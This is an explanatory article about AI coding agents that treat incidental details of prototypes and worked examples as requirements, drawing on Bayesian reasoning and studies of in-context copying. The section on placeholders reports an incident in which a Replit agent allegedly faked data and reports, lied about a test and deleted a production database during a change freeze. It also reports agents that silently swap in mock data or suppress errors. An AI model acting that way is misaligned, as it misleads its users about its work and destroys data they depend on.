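# When AI agents treat examples and prototypes as requirements

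## What a prototype shows and what it leaves unsaid

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a file editor or a command line. People who give work to an agent often describe what they want and also show it something, such as a mock-up of a web page, a clickable demo, a sample record, or a worked example of a good answer. Some features of what they show are binding, meaning that the finished work must have them. Others are illustrative, meaning that they help to explain the idea but the builder may change or drop them. The agent has to tell the two apart, usually without a list, and it can mistake either kind for the other.

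Most of the evidence on this comes from software, where a prototype is a partial or simulated version of a product, such as a mock-up or demo, made to show or test an idea.

### How a prototype reaches a coding agent

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, describes a loop in which the agent gathers context, acts, checks the result, and repeats until the task is complete. To fix failing tests, for example, it might run them, read the errors, search for the relevant files, edit those files, and run the tests again. The agent can read the whole project folder and run any command its user could type, so when it is unsure about a detail, it can often find the answer elsewhere in the project.

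The simplest prototype to give an agent is a picture. In OpenAI's *Workflows*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Codex, the user saves a screenshot or design mock and drags the file into the terminal alongside the written request. The agent can also fetch a design from Figma, a program for designing interfaces. In the sample prompt in OpenAI's *Figma designs to code*, the user asks the agent to compare the finished page with the Figma original "for both look and behavior". In another OpenAI guide, under the heading "Generate visual truth", an image model draws the mock. The user then attaches the chosen image to a new request.

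Source files give the agent more to work with. Anthropic's prototyping tool, Claude Design, produces working web pages, and Anthropic's *Using Claude Design for prototypes and UX* explains the handoff to the agent that will build the real product. The user gives a coding agent a prompt that links to a bundle containing the design files, the chat in which the user and the tool worked out the design, and a README file of instructions. The bundle is still small for something a product will be built from. OrchestKit's *Claude Design Orchestrator*, a set of developer notes from April 2026, puts the typical size at 2 to 20 kilobytes compressed.

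A written example needs no software. It can be one sample record in the prompt or an in-context example, which is a worked case that shows the model what its output should look like.

A prototype's form affects what the agent can learn from it. In a screenshot, a login box that accepts any password looks the same as one that works. In source files, the agent can read the line that accepts any password, but it can't tell from that line whether the author wanted it there.

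### More choices than anyone made

An instruction is underspecified when several materially different results would satisfy it. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when its wording and everything else available to the agent together fail to settle which actions the user intended. The same request can therefore be underspecified for one agent and clear for another that has access to the right file. *AM-Bench* (2026), a study of how agents handle underspecified requests, separates ambiguity, where the material supports several reasonable readings, from missingness, where a key requirement is absent.

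Many gaps are harmless. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, distinguish a speaker who truly doesn't mind ("use any reasonable color scheme") from one who has a preference and relies on the listener to infer it. They also allow for people who discover a preference only when they see a result they dislike. In their formal version, a task has a space of possible outputs and sets of explicit and implicit constraints. The acceptable outputs are those that meet all the constraints, so an output that breaks an implicit one fails even though nobody stated it. They define a task's specificity as, roughly, how closely the output has to match an example of what the user had in mind. It ranges from zero, where any output is acceptable, to a maximum where only an exact copy is.

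A prototype fits awkwardly into this scheme. It is one of many possible outputs, and it doesn't show how closely the final product should match it. The same page is consistent with both "something along these lines" and "exactly this". Usually the prototype isn't an acceptable output itself, because it has shortcuts that hardly anyone would want to release, such as a login that lets anyone in.

A prototype also has to settle details that a sentence can leave open by not mentioning them. The words "an invoice page" don't specify a currency, but a mock-up with realistic amounts on it has to use one. The philosopher Robert Hopkins argues in *Explaining Depiction* that a picture cannot show something as simply a table. It has to show a more specific one, such as a three-legged table with a square top. Pictures do leave some details open (none fixes a table's shape completely), but they can't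 leave out as much as words can.

Working code leaves even less open, because the program has to do something when the user presses the button. Wagner and colleagues compare turning ordinary language into code to translating into a language with grammatical gender. An English sentence about a nurse can leave the nurse's gender open, but the translator has to pick one or add words to keep it open. Whoever turns a request into a web page repeatedly faces that kind of choice, about fonts, date formats, and the number of rows in a table. Each choice looks equally definite on the finished page, whether or not anyone cared about it. An incidental feature is one that gets in this way, without its maker intending it as a requirement.

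Geometers have faced a similar problem since antiquity, because a proof about all triangles comes with a drawing of one triangle, whose angles have particular sizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diagrams and Diagrammatical Reasoning* describes Ken Manders's account, in which Euclid relied on the drawing only for properties that survive small changes to it, such as one angle lying inside another, and never took two lengths as equal because they looked equal. Even with this rule, a reader can mistake a feature of one drawing for a feature of all triangles. For example, a perpendicular from one corner falls inside an acute triangle but outside some obtuse ones. Software teams have a few conventions for marking what is incidental in a prototype, such as filler text in Latin, but no general rule as good as Euclid's.

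Lim, Stolterman and Tenenberg (2008) see incompleteness as a prototype's main strength because it lets the designer study some qualities and leave other decisions for later. A floor plan, for example, settles how the rooms connect without specifying a material for the walls. *The Anatomy of Prototypes* lists appearance, data, functionality, interactivity and spatial structure as aspects that a prototype might explore, and treats the choice between realistic and faked data as part of its level of detail. But the designer is the one who knows which aspects were under study, since even a page made only to try out a layout has data on it and buttons that do something.

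### The invoice page

Suppose a firm wants a web page where customers can see and pay their invoices. A product manager who doesn't program describes the page to an AI design tool and gets back a working prototype. The manager likes it, passes it to a coding agent, and asks the agent to build the real page.

| In the prototype | Binding or illustrative | What the firm needs |
|---|---|---|
| The company name "Acme Corp" | Illustrative: a placeholder, which holds a place until the real name arrives | The firm's own name |
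| Help text in lorem ipsum, the scrambled Latin that designers use as filler | Illustrative: a placeholder | Real help text |
| Three invoices, all in dollars | Illustrative: sample data, invented records that make the page look in use | Each customer's actual invoices, in any of five currencies |
| A login that accepts anything | The login is binding, its behavior is not | A login that checks who the customer is |
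| A Pay button that always succeeds | The button is binding, its behavior is not | A real payment, which can fail |
| A header in a certain blue | Binding | Exactly that blue, which the firm requires |

Even someone who read the prototype's files line by line couldn't tell which details are required, because no comment or label separates them from the invented ones. The stylesheet lists the required blue in the same form as a border gray that the design tool picked for no particular reason. In the invoice rows, the required dollar signs sit next to made-up amounts.

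An agent can probably recognize "Acme" and lorem ipsum as filler from general knowledge, because both are so common. The dollars are harder, because many firms bill only in dollars, and a faithful mock-up for one of those firms would look identical. Even if the agent guesses correctly that the dollars are just an example, it can't learn the five currencies from the prototype. In the terms of *AM-Bench*, the dollar signs are ambiguous and the list of currencies is missing. The agent would have to find that list in the firm's existing billing code, or ask for it.

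The README in a handoff bundle helps less than one might hope. Claude Design's *CODING AGENTS*, a README that a user published along with a project, describes the bundle's files as "prototypes, not production code" and instructs the agent to "recreate them pixel-perfectly". That separates appearance, which the agent should match, from the structure of the code, which it may discard. On the invoice page the agent would need a different distinction, because "Acme Corp" and the blue are both matters of appearance. The README also sensibly directs the agent to the chat for what the user actually wants, and to the user for anything ambiguous. The chat would settle the blue if the product manager mentioned the firm's colors there, but it wouldn't settle the currencies if they never came up.

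### Three errors

The agent might copy an incidental feature of the prototype, such as a dollar sign, into the real page's template. A customer who owes 4,000 euros would then see a bill for $4,000. Programmers call this hard-coding, which means writing a fixed value into a program where it should compute or fetch one.

The agent might also assume that anything missing from the prototype was left out on purpose. The prototype has no message for a declined card and no screen for a customer without invoices, and the agent concludes that the firm wants neither. This is usually a bad inference, because prototypes mostly follow the happy path, where every input is valid and nothing fails. A missing error message is therefore weak evidence that anybody chose to leave it out. Anthropic advises users of Claude Design to ask, before the handoff, how the design handles empty, error and loading states,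 which suggests that designs don't normally cover them. Still, some omissions are deliberate. If the page has no button for deleting an invoice, the firm may well want it that way, and an agent that filled in everything a typical invoice page has would wrongly add one.

The reverse error is to treat a binding detail as free to change. Here the agent replaces the prototype's blue in the header with the default color from the firm's component library. The firm can't use the page because the header had to be the prototype's blue, even though everything on the page works and the new color may look nicer.

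It is useful to distinguish these errors because fixing one can cause another. Telling the agent to treat the prototype as loose inspiration would make it less likely to keep the hard-coded dollars but more likely to change the blue, and telling it to "match it exactly" would do the opposite. Some errors are also easier to find afterwards, since a text search will find a leftover "Acme Corp" but not a missing error message. A single feature can also lead to two errors. An agent that copies the Pay button's automatic success will probably also fail to handle refused payments.

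### Throwaway prototypes, before AI tools and since

Software teams were faking parts of their prototypes long before AI agents. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, a 1975 book on managing software projects, Fred Brooks told them to "plan to throw one away; you will, anyhow". *Plan to Throw One Away*, a set of university course notes, credits this advice with helping to popularize rapid prototyping, the practice of building something rough and quick in order to learn from it. In a lecture on Brooks, Anderson (2000) said that a team that plans to discard its first system gains experience and useful feedback, while a team that delivers the throwaway to its customer gets an aggravated user who demands support. Anderson also concluded that everyone with a stake in a project needs to be taught what prototypes are for.

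Brooks later took back part of the slogan. *Mythical Man Month Planning for Change* (2011), a blog post on the book, quotes his 1995 admission that the slogan had assumed a "waterfall" process, in which a team finishes each stage before starting the next. By then he favored growing software in increments. The textbook passage *Prototyping to Throw Away* also treats growing a product out of a prototype as a respectable method, provided that the team plans for it from the beginning. It warns against building directly on a prototype made to answer one specific question, because doing so causes testing and maintenance problems later.

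Cito and Bork (2025) write in *Lost in Code Generation* that the people paying for a prototype have long found it hard not to treat it as finished when it has a polished interface. In their account, teams were protected because the engineers who built prototypes generally knew what they had put off, such as checking the data that users type in. This is a broad historical claim in a position paper, with no measurement behind it, but it seems plausible. A programmer who had typed the line that lets anyone log in to the invoice page would have a fair chance of remembering it when the real work began.

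AI tools have made it easy to produce a prototype without that knowledge. *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 people who build software by describing it to an AI tool. Fourteen were designers, product managers or user researchers, and their output included interactive prototypes and early versions of features. The study included only people who had used such tools, so it can't show how common the practice is. Cito and Bork argue that the generated system is a black box to creators without technical training, who assume it is correct if it runs. Their main example is Leonel Acevedo, a non-programmer who used AI to build a subscription service and found paying customers. The service then struggled under load, and attackers bypassed the subscription checks and ran up charges on exposed access keys. Cito and Bork call the product a "prototype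 in disguise", but present the case as an anecdote that doesn't show how often this happens.

When a coding agent builds from a prototype like this, it works from choices that another AI tool made on behalf of someone who may never have looked at them. Anthropic recommends that the engineer use the agent to build the feature "starting from the prototype rather than from scratch", and that the team connect the design tool to its existing code so that the prototype uses the firm's real components. That should help with appearance: if the firm's blue is already in its component library, the finished page will probably use it. It helps less with the faked behavior, which is now part of a prototype that looks even more like the finished product. If the agent asks about the dollars, the question goes to the product manager, who asked for a page where customers could see and pay their invoices,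 never mentioned dollars, and may not have noticed that the design tool had picked a currency.

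## Why a model takes a detail of an example for a rule

An agent that builds the invoice page for dollars only may have reasoned that, because all three example invoices are in dollars, they are evidence about the product. Or it may have copied the dollar sign with hardly any reasoning, because language models tend to continue patterns in their input. The finished page looks the same either way. Probability theory explains the mistake in the reasoning, and experiments show when language models copy from their input.

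### What three dollar invoices are evidence of

Suppose the agent thinks the product either bills only in dollars or bills in five currencies, using each equally often. The agent knows that the firm sells abroad, so before it opens the prototype it gives the dollars-only product a prior probability of 0.1 and the five-currency product 0.9. Then it sees three invoices, all in dollars.

Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the agent multiplies each prior by a likelihood, which is the probability of seeing exactly this evidence if that possibility were true. Imagine that someone picked the three invoices at random from the product's real ones. A dollars-only product would yield three dollar invoices every time, so its likelihood is 1. A five-currency product would yield them with probability 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5, or 1/125. The updated probability that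 the product is dollars-only is then

(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/125) = 0.1 / 0.1072 ≈ 0.93

Three rows of sample data have made an unlikely idea nearly certain, and the arithmetic is correct. Psychologists who study how people generalize call this effect the size principle. When examples are drawn at random from a category, each one that fits both a narrow category and a broad one makes the narrow one more probable relative to the broad one, because the broad one could easily have produced something else. If a category contains k equally likely values, the likelihood of n examples that fit it is (1/k)ⁿ, so the narrow category's advantage multiplies with each new example. A child who hears a new word applied to three Dalmatians therefore has good reason to think it means "Dalmatian" rather than "dog".

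But a design tool made up the prototype's three invoices, and it would probably have put dollars in them for a five-currency product too. If it would have used dollars regardless, the likelihood of seeing only dollars is 1 under both possibilities, so the invoices carry no information about currencies and the probability of a dollars-only product stays at 0.1. The agent's mistake is to assume that the example was made by drawing invoices at random from the category, which theorists call "strong sampling". Under "weak sampling", the examples arose independently of the category and happened to fit it, so they can rule out possibilities but can't change the relative probabilities of those that remain.

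An agent will seldom know for certain how the rows were produced. The last column of this table gives the result for an agent that is 90 percent confident the rows were drawn at random and allows a 10 percent chance that the designer would have typed dollars anyway.

| Dollar invoices seen | Random draws from real use | Dollars typed regardless | A 10 percent chance of "typed regardless" |
|---|---|---|---|
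| 1 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 10 | above 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.53 |

Even that small suspicion lowers the probability after three invoices from 0.93 to about a half, and no number of dollar invoices could raise it above roughly 0.53. A tool that defaults to dollars can fill thirty rows as easily as three, so the extra rows add almost no evidence.

A single euro invoice is more informative than all the dollar invoices. A dollars-only product can't issue one, so that product's likelihood and updated probability are both zero, however the sample was chosen. But the euro invoice doesn't supply the list of five currencies. Suppose the agent also considers a product that bills only in dollars and euros, and gives it 0.1 of the prior probability previously assigned to the five-currency product. If two dollar invoices and one euro invoice were drawn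 at random, their likelihood would be 1/8 under the two-currency product and 1/125 under the five-currency one. The two-currency product would then have an updated probability of about 0.66. Varied sample data can remove one wrong reading and suggest another, which is a reason to label it as well.

The same method shows why a missing failure message is little evidence that payments never fail. Suppose that a tenth of real payments fail. Three real payments picked at random would all succeed with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73, so even three real successes would be weak evidence against failures. If a prototype's Pay button always succeeds, three successes there provide no evidence about whether real payments fail.

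A coincidence can also be evidence that a detail is required. If the header's exact shade of blue matches the firm's logo, and the tool could have picked any of thousands of blues, the match would be surprising unless someone wanted it. An agent that replaces the blue with a default color ignores the same kind of evidence that it overweighted in the case of the dollars.

People also adjust somewhat for where examples come from. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, tested the size principle on problems in which people judge how widely a property applies. People followed the principle more often when the problem made random sampling explicit than when the sampling was weak or unspecified, but they didn't follow it consistently.

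### How a model copies from its prompt

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from all the text so far. In-context learning means that the model adapts its output to instructions or worked examples in that text, while its weights (the numbers fixed in training) stay the same. This is why giving an agent a sample record can help.

A model takes a detail of an example for a rule partly because it copies earlier text. Components called attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the position where the model is predicting the next one. Some heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it there. If "Total:" has come before a dollar sign twice, these heads make a dollar sign more likely after the third "Total:". Other heads perform more abstract operations, and at least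 one known kind counteracts copying.

In most tests, a model that copies a similar example and a model that works out the rule give the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which the model did. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the answers differ. One prompt defines four endings for made-up words: -il for "small", -or for "big", -um for "one" and -nak for "many". It also includes examples of three of the four possible combinations, gib-il-um (small, one), vok-il-nak (small, many) and zud-or-um (big, one). The model has to give the form of "wug" for big and many. Under the definitions, the answer is wug-or-nak. A model that copies the last ending from the closest example, zud-or-um, gives wug-or-um. The words and endings change with every prompt, so a model can't have memorized them.

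Their main measure, P(copy), compares the probabilities that the model assigns to these two answers. It is the copied answer's share of the two combined, so 0.5 means that the model has no preference. They also had each model write the form without any candidates to choose from. Here are ten of the 17 models they tested, with the number of weights in millions (M) or billions (B):

| Model | P(copy) | Prompts on which it wrote the correct form |
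|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.91 | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.86 | 0% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.80 | 3% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.58 | 1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.50 | 6% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.21 | 30% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.09 | 43% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.09 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.02 | 72% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 93% |

Of the 17 models, six clearly favored the copied answer (P(copy) of 0.70 or more), eight clearly favored the correct one (0.30 or less), and three fell in between. A model with a low P(copy) can still produce a wrong answer. OLMo-2 7B usually preferred the correct form to the copied one, but when it had to write the form itself, it left out one of the two endings on 63 percent of prompts.

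Yang and colleagues blocked each model's attention to a few words of the prompt at a time to find out which part was responsible for its answer. Pythia 2.8B normally favored the copied answer by about eight to one. When they blocked the ending of the closest example, it favored the correct answer by about thirteen to one. Qwen3 8B depended on the question instead. When they blocked the word "many", or whichever value the question asked for, it went from overwhelmingly favoring the correct answer to favoring the copied one.

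The copying models represented the request internally but had trouble producing an answer that no example showed. Yang and colleagues took a model's internal state from a prompt that asked for the other value and inserted it at the corresponding word. Every model then moved toward the newly requested form if the prompt already contained it. If it didn't, the Pythia models rarely produced that form.

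### Training that changed copying

Yang and colleagues also tried to train a model to copy less. They continued training SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model with a P(copy) of 0.82, on ordinary text, but replaced 3 percent of that text with synthetic documents. Each document defined a set of endings and then gave queries about them with answers. After 50 million tokens, P(copy) was close to zero and the model wrote the correct form on 56 percent of prompts. By the end of the run it wrote the correct form almost every time, with no measurable loss on general text.

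Exposure to real passages that define a term and later use it had no such effect, and the model kept copying as before. In a smaller version of the model, Yang and colleagues penalized ten attention heads that favored the copied answer. Those heads almost completely stopped attending to the closest example's ending, but that didn't give the model a way to build the missing form, which it still never wrote.

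The synthetic documents didn't need to include queries about combinations they hadn't shown. In the smaller model, they worked just as well when every queried combination had already appeared on another word. The successful documents all gave the model repeated practice in answering from definitions that held only within a single document.

The improvement was mostly limited to the kind of task the models had practiced. Yang and colleagues trained five models of 7 to 8 billion weights on the synthetic documents, and all five reached or came close to a perfect score on the made-up words. None showed a clear overall gain on outside tests of combining known parts in new ways. In a separate experiment, another model rewrote real documents as short exercises, each with a definition and a question that could only be answered from that definition. Fine-tuning SmolLM2-1.7B on these exercises made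 it better at sorting texts into classes with made-up names, by 17.6 percentage points on one dataset, 17.2 on another and 3.7 on a third, but didn't change its performance on the made-up words.

If agents are similar, the training most likely to help would be practice on the job itself, using prototypes paired with the different products their owners wanted. General practice in following definitions might help little. These are long extrapolations from word endings, and Yang and colleagues trained no model larger than 8 billion weights.

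### Correct examples that mislead

A correct example can still make a model's answers worse. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 labeled sentences and asked them to classify another sentence as positive or negative. They then edited some of the examples to reverse their sentiment and changed the labels to match, so each edited example was still correct. For instance, a positive sentence calling a film wonderful would become a negative one saying "I can't say" that the film is wonderful. They did not change the sentences that the models had to classify.

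Llama-2-7B classified 100 percent of the test sentences correctly when none of the examples were edited, 95.0 percent when half were, 80.3 percent when three quarters were, and 56.9 percent when all were. With no examples at all, it scored 96.4 percent, higher than with any of the edited sets. As a control, Qiu and colleagues replaced the examples with neutral statements of fact, such as one about the sun rising in the east. The model's accuracy then fell only to 85.6 percent, so most of the damage came from what the edited examples had in common and not from the loss of useful ones.

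This resembles the dollar invoices. A model has some reason to treat a twist that reverses the sentiment as part of the task if all 32 examples contain one, and much less if half the examples are ordinary. Qiu and colleagues similarly describe the model's prediction as an average over hypotheses about the task, weighted by the evidence in the examples. They call this "an explanatory abstraction" and don't claim that it fully describes what happens inside the model.

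Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can also take too much from an example. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested five such models on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and on graduate-level science questions. For each problem, they found the most similar one in a collection of 114,000 solved problems and put its full solution, written by a strong reasoning model, in the prompt. Accuracy fell for every model on both tests. It fell by roughly 6 to 16 percent on the mathematics problems with one worked example, and by up to 35 percent with three.

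In one case, the worked example had a rule forbidding certain adjacent pairs. In the new problem, people sat in a row of sixteen chairs, and the only restriction was that no one could sit between two other people. The model assumed that no two people could sit next to each other. In another case, the example and the new problem both used the digits 1 to 8. The example split them into two groups that each add up to about 18, and the model carried this split over to a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. This case is less damning than Wang and colleagues suggest when they call it a misapplied shortcut. When each digit appears once, divisibility by 11 does force the digits in odd positions and those in even positions to add up to 18 each. The model borrowed a correct intermediate result without deriving it, and it still needed the separate condition that the last digit be even.

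Wang and colleagues then tried to limit the copying. In their simplest method, the model reasons with the example in view, then writes its final answer from only the question and that reasoning. This did better than using one example in the ordinary way, but no better than using no example. In a longer method, the model compares the two problems, notes which techniques carry over, and solves the new problem without seeing the example's solution. On the mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 scored 48 percent with this method, compared with 34 percent when it answered directly.

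Some of that gain probably comes from the additional computation. On the same problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the smaller models, scored 48.0 percent with the longer method and 46.7 percent by taking the most common of three independent answers. The model read the question the same number of times in both cases. An extended version of the method, in which the model also revises its own reasoning, did slightly worse on those problems than a vote among 32 answers. Even so, the results show that a worked example can help when the model extracts a method from it and then works without the example.

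More examples don't reliably fix the problem. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) had seven models sort written software requirements into functional ones (what the system should do) and non-functional ones (such as how fast or secure it should be). They gave the models between zero and 160 examples, chosen because their wording resembled the requirement being sorted. On the larger of the two datasets, four models, including GPT-4o, did best with about 5 to 20 examples and slowly got worse with more. DeepSeek-V3 leveled off, and Mistral-7B kept improving.

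An ideal reasoner wouldn't lose accuracy from extra relevant examples, so the decline must have a cause other than the size principle. Tang and colleagues attribute it partly to how well each model handles long prompts. They measured accuracy, not copying, so their result is a warning about filling a prompt with examples but does little to explain why an agent would keep a dollar sign.

### Whether larger and newer models copy less

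On the made-up words, larger models copied less in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and OLMo-2 families. P(copy) for Qwen2.5 was 0.86 at 0.5 billion weights, 0.49 at 1.5 billion, 0.10 at 3 billion and 0.02 at 7 billion. In the Pythia family, P(copy) fell from 0.91 at 410 million weights to 0.73 at 2.8 billion, but rose to 0.83 at 6.9 billion and was 0.80 at 12 billion. Across families, size matters less than training. Pythia 12B, from a family released in 2023, still copied, while the newer Qwen3 1.7B, with about a seventh as many weights, mostly didn't.

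Yang and colleagues tracked the change in OLMo-2 7B using copies of the model that its developers had published from different stages of training. Early on, the closest example influenced the answer more than the question did. This reversed between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens of training. The model's accuracy in choosing among four candidates rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the share of prompts on which it wrote the missing form reached 15 percent only at about 3.6 trillion. Most of the other training runs that ended in success followed a similar order, although some went back and forth.

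The sentiment experiment supports the same conclusion. With all 32 examples edited, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.0 percent and Llama-3.1-70B scored 100. The newer Gemma-4 models scored 83.2 percent at 2 billion weights and 99.9 percent at 31 billion, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 99.4. There were exceptions, such as Llama-2-13B doing better than Llama-2-70B, and the task is so easy that most of these models need no examples for it. Qiu and colleagues also used harder logic problems, adding irrelevant facts to the eight worked examples and reordering the premises. On the hardest set, Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 75.0 to 69.7 percent, while Qwen3.5-27B's fell only from 87.1 to 86.6.

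The reasoning experiments are less encouraging. Wang and colleagues report the effect of adding worked examples for models with up to 32 billion weights, and the largest also lost accuracy as they added more. Their examples were long and closely matched to the problem, so the model may have been more likely to reuse them than a labeled sentence. The examples may also have interfered with reasoning the model would have done well without them.

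Unlike these models, agents can look around and discover that something in their instructions is wrong. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use this ability. They ran agents on existing benchmarks, stopped them where a mistake was likely, and saved everything the agents had seen up to then. They could then give many models the same situation and ask each for its next action. In one group of web browsing and software repair tasks, the instructions contained ambiguous, incomplete or misleading information, and the problem became apparent only as the agent worked.

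Another AI model judged whether each action was faithful to the evidence the agent had. On this group of tasks, it rated 49 percent of actions clearly unfaithful for Qwen2.5-7B, 35 percent for GPT-4o, 24 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 20 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer versions also did better than older ones in the Gemini family, by 14 percentage points, and in the Llama family, by 4. Larger models didn't always do better, since Qwen2.5-72B did slightly worse than Qwen2.5-32B. These rates are approximate, because the judging model agreed with human annotators on only about three quarters of a sample of 160 cases. The tasks also test misleading instructions in general, and an incidental detail in a prototype is a milder case because it need not be false.

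On balance, newer models seem to copy less, and larger ones usually do too. The best evidence comes from short tasks with one right answer.

### From short tasks to a whole prototype

The strongest models in these experiments are much weaker than those that run coding agents in late 2026. A current agent given a written list of five currencies and a mock-up with dollar signs would probably follow the list. This case is the closest equivalent of the made-up-word task, in which the prompt always contains the rule and the task tests only whether the model uses it.

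The invoice page is harder than this task because the prototype doesn't include the list of currencies. A model with a P(copy) of zero could still build a dollars-only page if it treated the three invoices as a fair sample of the firm's business. Better inference alone wouldn't help, since even a perfect calculation under that assumption would give 0.93. The model would have to account for the possibility that a design tool had invented the rows. None of the five language-model studies varied the information models had about the origin of their examples, so they can't show how well models make that adjustment.

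Also, nobody in these experiments told Pythia to reproduce the closest example, whereas someone handing off a prototype may well ask the agent to match the design exactly. An agent that keeps the dollar sign under that instruction may be following it, and making the agent less prone to copying wouldn't necessarily change the result.

The models in these experiments had to generate the wrong ending or the borrowed step. When an agent edits the prototype's own files, the dollar sign is already there and will reach the finished page unless the agent removes it.

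## How the mistake shows in finished software

A leftover from a prototype tends to look fine on the day of delivery, because it looked fine in the prototype. It comes to light when something happens that the prototype never showed, such as a refused card or a customer in another country. On the invoice page, six common patterns would look like this:

| Pattern | What the prototype contained | What the agent built | How it shows |
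|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholders kept | "Acme Corp" and help text in lorem ipsum | A template with the same words in it | Customers see another firm's name, or scrambled Latin |
| Sample data kept | Three invented invoices | A page that shows those three always, or whenever the billing service fails | Every customer has the same invoices, perhaps only during an outage |
| Limits inferred from samples | Dollar amounts, short names, three rows | A fixed dollar sign, a narrow name column, no way to page through a long list | Wrong currency, cut-off names, an endless page for a customer with 900 invoices |
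| Happy path only | No empty, loading, error or refused state | Code that handles success | A blank page for a new customer, or "Paid" after the bank declined the card |
| Simulated login or payment kept | A login that accepts anything, a Pay button that always succeeds | The same behavior behind a convincing form | Strangers can open a customer's account, and the money never arrives |
| Technical structure kept | One page that stores its data in the browser | A product with no database behind it | An invoice paid on a laptop is still unpaid on the customer's phone |

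Most of these have documented cases, but few of the cases began with a prototype that someone gave to an agent. Usually someone described an app in words and the agent invented the sample data. The cases are therefore better evidence of what leftovers look like than of where they come from.

### Placeholders and sample data

A placeholder that works is harder to spot than lorem ipsum. BuildBetter, whose prototyping tool exports pages as HTML, warns engineers that images in an export still load from the captured website. If an agent keeps those image addresses, the finished page looks right until that website moves an image.

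A placeholder can also be a key, the secret code that identifies a program to an outside service. A January 2026 study by Columbia University's DAPLab research group includes such a case. The researchers built more than 15 applications with five AI coding tools (Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit), adding to each over repeated rounds of prompting. They recorded every failure, from small display errors to crashes, and sorted the hundreds they found into nine patterns. They report which patterns appeared in which tools, but not how often. They tested the tools as of November 2025, so the models are about a year old.

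One app was a journal with a button labeled "Generate AI Summary". The agent had connected the button to an outside service with a placeholder key and never asked for a real one. When the service rejected the call, the app displayed a fixed sentence beginning "Today was a good day…", which a user who had had a good day might have mistaken for a real summary.

In what programmers call a silent fallback, the code tries the real source first and, if that fails, returns data prepared in advance without telling anyone. An invoice page with a silent fallback would pass every test run while the billing service was working. During an outage, it would show customers invoices that nobody had sent, which is worse than an error message because somebody might try to pay one.

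Users of several tools complain about this mistake. In *Feedback on Claude's tendency to produce fallback/mock implementations*, a thread on Replit's forum, one user reports catching code that would "generate UUID if no match exists", which means it would invent a new ID when a lookup found nothing. On the invoice page, a customer whose record didn't turn up might then get a new, empty account and conclude that they owed nothing. In *Stop using mock data!*, a user of Google's AI Studio describes giving Gemini example calls to the user's own web service, along with the results. Gemini repeatedly replaced the service's live data with invented data, often while adding something unrelated. These complaints don't show how common the problem is, because people seldom post about it when a tool uses real data as it should.

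The best-known complaint came from the investor Jason Lemkin, who in July 2025 was building a commercial product with the AI agent of Replit, a service for building and hosting apps, and posting about it daily. On July 17 he wrote that the agent kept "covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data, fake reports" and that it had lied about a test. He later posted that it had deleted the production database during a freeze on changes. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the posts, especially the deletion. Masad promised to separate development databases from production ones and said that the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documentation. Because his reply mainly concerns the deletion, the evidence for the fake data is Lemkin's posts, and nothing in them suggests that the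 agent copied the data from a prototype.

### Limits and missing states

An agent working from dollar samples can infer subtler limits than a fixed dollar sign. Many billing systems store amounts in a currency's smallest unit, so $50.00 is stored as 5000 cents, and the page divides by 100 before showing the figure. The yen has no smaller unit in use, so a page built from dollar samples would show an invoice for 5,000 yen as 50.00, even with the correct currency symbol. A tester who used only the prototype's dollar amounts would not see the error.

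In a related fault, the result stays the same whatever the user enters. *EvoGenUI-Bench* (2026), a test of models that build interfaces over several turns of conversation, describes a drone simulator made by Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model in the test. The tester changed one control setting from 2.20 to 1.0, then 1.5, then 0.5. The page displayed each new setting, but every run ended with 100.0 percent overshoot and a settling time of 10.00 seconds. The benchmark attributes this to the setting never reaching the calculation, so the agent didn't necessarily hard-code the results, though a user couldn't tell the difference.

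Happy-path code often hides the failures it doesn't handle. In another version of the journal app's fault, the request for a summary failed and the code caught the error, but only logged it to the developer console, which most people never open. The screen displayed "Generating…" indefinitely. The DAPLab researchers conclude that agents prioritize code that runs over code that is correct, and regularly suppress errors that users need to know about.

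Automated tests can have the same gap. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026), a report on building software with AI, describes a text-generating feature that produced empty output because the language model's reply had hit its length limit. The tests passed because they replaced the model with a mock, which returns a prepared answer, and so never covered a reply that was cut short.

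### Fake locks and borrowed structure

The best evidence of demo behavior in live software comes from a security audit. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, collected 9,041 open-source applications written almost entirely by Claude Code or Lovable, an AI app builder. They audited a random 200 of those that were live on the internet. AI tools proposed possible flaws, and two of the researchers agreed that 1,186 of them were exploitable.

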